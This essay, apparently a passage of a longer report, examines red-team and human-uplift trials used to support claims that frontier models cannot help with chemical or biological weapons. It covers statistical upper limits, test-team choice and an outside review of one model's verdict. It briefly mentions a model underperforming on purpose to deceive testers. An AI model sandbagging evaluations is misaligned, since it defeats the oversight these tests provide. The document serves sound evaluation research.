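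Full human trials are too slow to repeat for every model, so Vaccaro, Song and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, using results from earlier trials. This could work as long as people keep using models the same way. But a prediction based on trials in which people chatted with 2025 models would probably have missed what RAND found a few months later, when the operator no longer had to choose the steps.

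## Whether a test team can stand in for real attackers

Evaluators can't recruit terrorists or a foreign weapons program, so the people in a human-AI trial are always substitutes. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run such trials or were running one. It reports that the students and professionals who stand in for attackers differ from them in motives, incentives and constraints. A developer making an inability claim about human-AI teams therefore has to explain why the substitutes' failure is evidence that attackers would fail.

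### Replacing attackers with a stronger team

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer proposes that evaluators test the model with a red team at least as capable as the attackers they worry about. If the red team can't get the model to do the harmful task, the attackers probably can't either. Clymer calls this human-bounding elicitation because the red team's best result serves as an upper limit on what the attackers could do. A model that underperforms on purpose could deceive skilled testers too, so Clymer treats that as a separate problem.

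The argument then becomes "a comparison of labor and skills". In Clymer's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who would use the model, and each is probably more skilled.

Total labor can be misleading, though. If the contractors work for three months, they put in 25 person-years. Ten terrorists who each spend two years on an attack put in only 20, but each of them has eight times as long as any contractor. That extra time matters if success depends on one person slowly learning a long series of skills, but not if the contractors can divide up the task.

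The comparison should also include skill with AI. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that someone who had never used generative AI might get little from it today but succeed after six months of practice. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes attackers by computing power too. An attacker with money can run many copies of a model and have them do much of the work, so comparing the number of people isn't enough.

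Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that the choice of team can change the result. A panel of experts and a group of the company's own science fellows worked with the model from similar instructions. The experts rated their scenarios largely feasible, but the fellows' plans were rated only marginally feasible because they had significant gaps. The experts may have been generous, since they had helped write the scenarios they rated. Still, a developer that tested only the fellows would have had a more reassuring result to report.

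Clymer doubts that any developer could assemble a red team to match the whole machine-learning research community. Lone terrorists are not part of that community, but they can read what it publishes. The contractors can read it too during the test, so they keep their advantage over them. However, the community keeps working after the test ends and the contractors stop. According to the AI Security Institute, better elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A terrorist using next year's methods may therefore get much more from the same model than the contractors did.

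Clymer suggests either forecasting how much methods will improve or repeating the test as they improve. Repeating the test is an option only if the model stays secure on the developer's servers, so a developer that has published the weights has to rely mainly on the forecast.

It is also harder to assemble a test team that is more capable than stronger attackers. A developer can easily find contractors who are clearly better than a novice, but a skilled group may include people as good as anyone the developer can hire, and a state's secret data may leave even excellent testers at a disadvantage.

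### What five failed teams can prove

Even a well-chosen red team proves little if it is small. The failure of all five teams in Anthropic's weapons trial, for example, leaves an upper limit of 45 percent on the success rate. If each team has a chance p of success, the chance that all n teams fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5 percent of the time:

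> Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula with any level of confidence. The limit falls slowly as the number of teams grows:

| Independent teams, all of which fail | 95 percent upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one team succeeds, the developer needs 93 teams in total to support the 5 percent limit.

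A small test can also easily miss a dangerous model. If one team in five would succeed with it, all five teams in a test will fail about a third of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this mistake false certification and points out that a laboratory already has the data it needs to publish an upper limit on the success rate. A developer that reports five failures out of five should print the upper limit of 45 percent next to that result.

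An early study by RAND had the same problem. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND randomly assigned 15 red-team cells to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a 2023 language model. The difference in the plans' viability was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), but with 15 cells, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert red-teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists but can't establish how much a model helps a whole population of users.

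Fifty-nine teams may be affordable if the test is short. With two people per team, each working 16 hours at $200 an hour, they would cost about $380,000. But a real group could work for months. Fifty-nine teams of three working for six months would use almost 90 person-years, and the developer would have to find 59 suitable biologists willing to spend half a year on the test. A developer with a limited budget has to choose between many short tests and a few long ones. It makes sense to start with a few long tests by the strongest teams available, because one success may be enough to refute the claim. Paying for more teams is worthwhile only if those teams fail.

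Trials with individuals are easier to enlarge. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. If half of 110 participants used a model and none of them succeeded, the upper limit on their success rate would be about 5 percent.

All these figures hold only if the teams are independent and resemble a random sample of the attackers. In practice, one company recruits them, gives them the same instructions and supplies the same software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's composition, instructions, number of rounds and access to tools can significantly affect what it finds. If none of the 59 teams had a good agent, the 5 percent limit does not apply to groups that have one.

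### Why hundreds of automated runs don't solve this

A developer could run the model by itself 300 times, see it fail every time, and report an upper limit of 1 percent on its success rate. That limit is correct for the set-up tested, but the runs only measure how much the model's output varies when the prompt, tools and budget stay the same. Results also vary between skilled operators, who would use different prompts and tools and notice different mistakes.

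For example, if one skilled operator in ten knows a method that makes the model succeed half the time, and nobody else ever succeeds, the average success rate is 5 percent. The table shows how often three tests would miss the danger completely in this case.

| Test | Total runs | Chance of no success |
|---|---|---|
| One operator's set-up, run 300 times | 300 | 90% |
| 30 operators' set-ups, each run 10 times | 300 | 4% |
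| 59 operators' set-ups, each run once | 59 | 5% |

The first test would usually give the developer an upper limit of 1 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. Running it another 10,000 times wouldn't help, because every run would still depend on whether the one operator who built the set-up knows the method.

Published results often leave unclear what the number of trials means. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted different challenges, each with 30 attempts, and Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can be used directly as the number of independent trials in the formula above. A score of 0 percent reported without a count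 is even less useful, since it may be rounded.

Evaluators can partly fix the problem by asking several engineers to build set-ups independently, which is much cheaper than a trial with teams. This covers differences in how operators prepare, but not in what they do during a run. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly finds that automated tests are reproducible but limited at modeling the back-and-forth of real misuse. It recommends that evaluators state which attacker each test represents. A test consisting of 300 runs of one set-up represents an attacker who uses that set-up and never intervenes.

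### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence for Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. They agreed that it probably didn't, but had three complaints about how Anthropic reached its verdict.

The first was that the verdict depended too heavily on subjective judgments by a few people, possibly fewer than ten. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. One of them gave it 0, so the median would have dropped from about 3 to 0 if either of the others had done the same. A small panel also tends to favor an inability claim, because the claim depends mostly on how much the best operator can get from the model, and a panel of 30 is much more likely than a panel of three to include someone who gets help worth a 4.

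The reviewers also objected that no third party had checked the verdict on chemical and biological weapons, although outside groups had examined a near-final version of the model for other risks. Frontier Design Group helped run the rice exercise, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded a test on designing RNA sequences, but helping with one test is different from judging whether all the tests together support the verdict. The reviewers thought an outside assessor should at least see all the unpublished data behind the verdict and get answers to follow-up questions. This is a strong point, since the evidence is largely subjective and the company interpreting it also wants to release the model. It also applies to the review itself, because reviewers who rely only on the public evidence can't detect a problem in what Anthropic withheld.

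The third complaint was that the model may have had too little computing power in the RNA test to show what it could do. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours, a graphics processor and a million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At the wages they quoted, $150 to $250 an hour, the human time alone would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens.

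However, cost is a poor guide to whether the model's score would have kept rising with a larger budget. Anthropic also ran the test with a 24-hour limit, two million tokens and reports from eight attempts by an earlier model, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. This suggests the first score was not the model's best, but the extra tokens, the extra time or the reports could each explain the gain. Publishing scores at several budgets, as the reviewers suggested, would settle this.

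A higher score might not have changed the verdict. Mythos 5.1 had already beaten three-quarters of the human participants on average, and the verdict depended on weaknesses that people found, such as poor judgment and a lack of new ideas.

### More automated tests or more people

The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts, but also to develop new automated tests quickly. They had found no new automated test for CB-2 since May. They worried that human tests would become too slow as models improve, particularly if a company starts using a powerful model internally before it finishes testing.

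Speed is a good reason to automate more tests, since a human trial needs new recruits for every model. But Mythos 5.1 already did well on many automated tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged about 0.22. More tests of this kind would probably produce more high scores, which can't support an inability claim. New tests would be useful only if they measured abilities the model seems to lack.

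That is difficult, because original ideas and good judgment are hard for software to mark. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. Anthropic had this problem with an automatically marked test of whether models can design DNA fragments that get past the screening done by DNA-synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, a low score that a developer could cite as evidence of inability. But the marking could reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work, so Anthropic plans to drop the test.

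The reviewers are right that Anthropic needs faster tests, but automated tests can't yet replace human ones for this threshold. They are more useful for deciding when a human test is necessary. If a model fails well-chosen tests of every narrow skill a weapon would require, the developer may be able to postpone the next expert trial. If it passes most of them, as Mythos 5.1 did, only a trial with people can show whether the remaining weaknesses would stop a real team. NAAIMES likewise recommends automated tests as a baseline or screening tool alongside human review.

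### How much confidence the argument can support

The number of teams is only one source of doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a small part of the cyber inability argument from Goemans and colleagues, with seven components that all had to hold. It calculated that 95 percent confidence in that part required about 99.3 percent confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 90 percent confidence in each, confidence in that part would be only 48 percent.

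An argument based on a red team easily has seven components:

1. The team is at least as skilled as the attackers.
2. It had enough time and computing power.
3. The task resembles the real harm.
4. The graders judged the results correctly.
5. The model tried its best and didn't refuse.
6. There were enough teams.
7. Methods won't improve much before the next test.

If all 59 teams in a trial failed, a developer could be 95 percent confident that the success rate is no higher than 5 percent, but the doubt left in this sixth component would use up the whole allowance, leaving none for the other components. Raising confidence in the sixth component to 99.3 percent would take 97 teams, all of which would have to fail. These figures treat statistical confidence as a degree of belief, which is only roughly right. A developer that is 70 percent sure its team matches the attackers can't be more than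 70 percent sure of the whole argument, however many teams it tests.

Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely some of the template's defeaters were to hold. They put the probability that attackers have better datasets than the evaluators at 73 percent, and the probability that evaluators can't see how others have enhanced a model at 62 percent. These estimates came from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing experts in different fields. The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the process ten times, but 50 copies of one model are not a sample of 50 experts, just as 300 automated runs are not a sample of 300 operators.

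The numbers are therefore weak evidence about the risks. The creators of the method that Barrett and colleagues used warn that its absolute values mean little and recommend it for comparisons, such as deciding which part of an argument needs the most work. For a claim based on a red team, the weakest parts are probably how well the team matches the attackers and the assumption about future methods. A developer would usually do better to improve those than to add a tenth team of the same kind. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that outsiders look for defeaters, because a developer arguing for its own model's safety will tend to overlook them.

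### What to record and when to test again

Much of the current guidance on elicitation is about automated tests. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record every change they make to the prompts or settings, why they made it and how it affected the results. It also advises them to keep full logs, note the model's exact version and whether its safeguards were on, and report the uncertainty in each score. It explicitly leaves out human uplift studies and assessments by experts. For uplift studies, it refers readers to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which gives preliminary guidance on everything from a study's design to its documentation.

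Some of the guidance for automated evaluations needs adjusting for a red team. NAAIMES tells evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of problems and report scores from another, since tuning on the test can inflate the score. An attacker has only one target and can tune to it for as long as necessary. A red team's failure is stronger evidence of inability if the team could do the same. The developer should let at least some teams keep working on the scored task, and say which ones did.

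Published accounts of human trials often leave out basic facts. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that a developer's report may not reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an operation. For an inability claim, the developer should publish at least:

- which attacker the team represents, and how its skills, time and budget compare with that attacker's
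- how the developer recruited the participants, and how much practice they had with the model
- how many teams started, how many finished and how many succeeded, with the upper limit this implies
- the pass mark, set before the test, and how far the graders agreed

Security may prevent the developer from publishing the task itself, but it can show that to an outside assessor.

The model also has to stay the same throughout the test. Another interviewee noticed that a supposedly unchanged model refused more and more often, because its provider had updated it. A trial lasting several months could test several different systems, and its failures might reflect new safeguards rather than inability. Paskov and colleagues propose that developers guarantee researchers access to a fixed version.

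Keeping that version also makes retesting more informative. When better agent software comes out, a new team can use it with both the old model and the latest one. If the team succeeds with the old model, the original claim no longer holds, even though the model hasn't changed. If the team succeeds only with the latest model, the original claim may still hold.

Setting a fixed date for the next test is simple, but that date can be too late, since a useful method may appear the week after the last test. The developer could also run a cheap automated test every month with the best public tools, and repeat the human test whenever the score rises by a preset amount. The repeat should include both new and returning experts. In Anthropic's tests, biology experts who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1's help as equal to or lower than Mythos 5's, a comparison that newcomers couldn't have made.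 But returning experts have had practice, so a higher score from them alone might mean only that they have become better at using the model.
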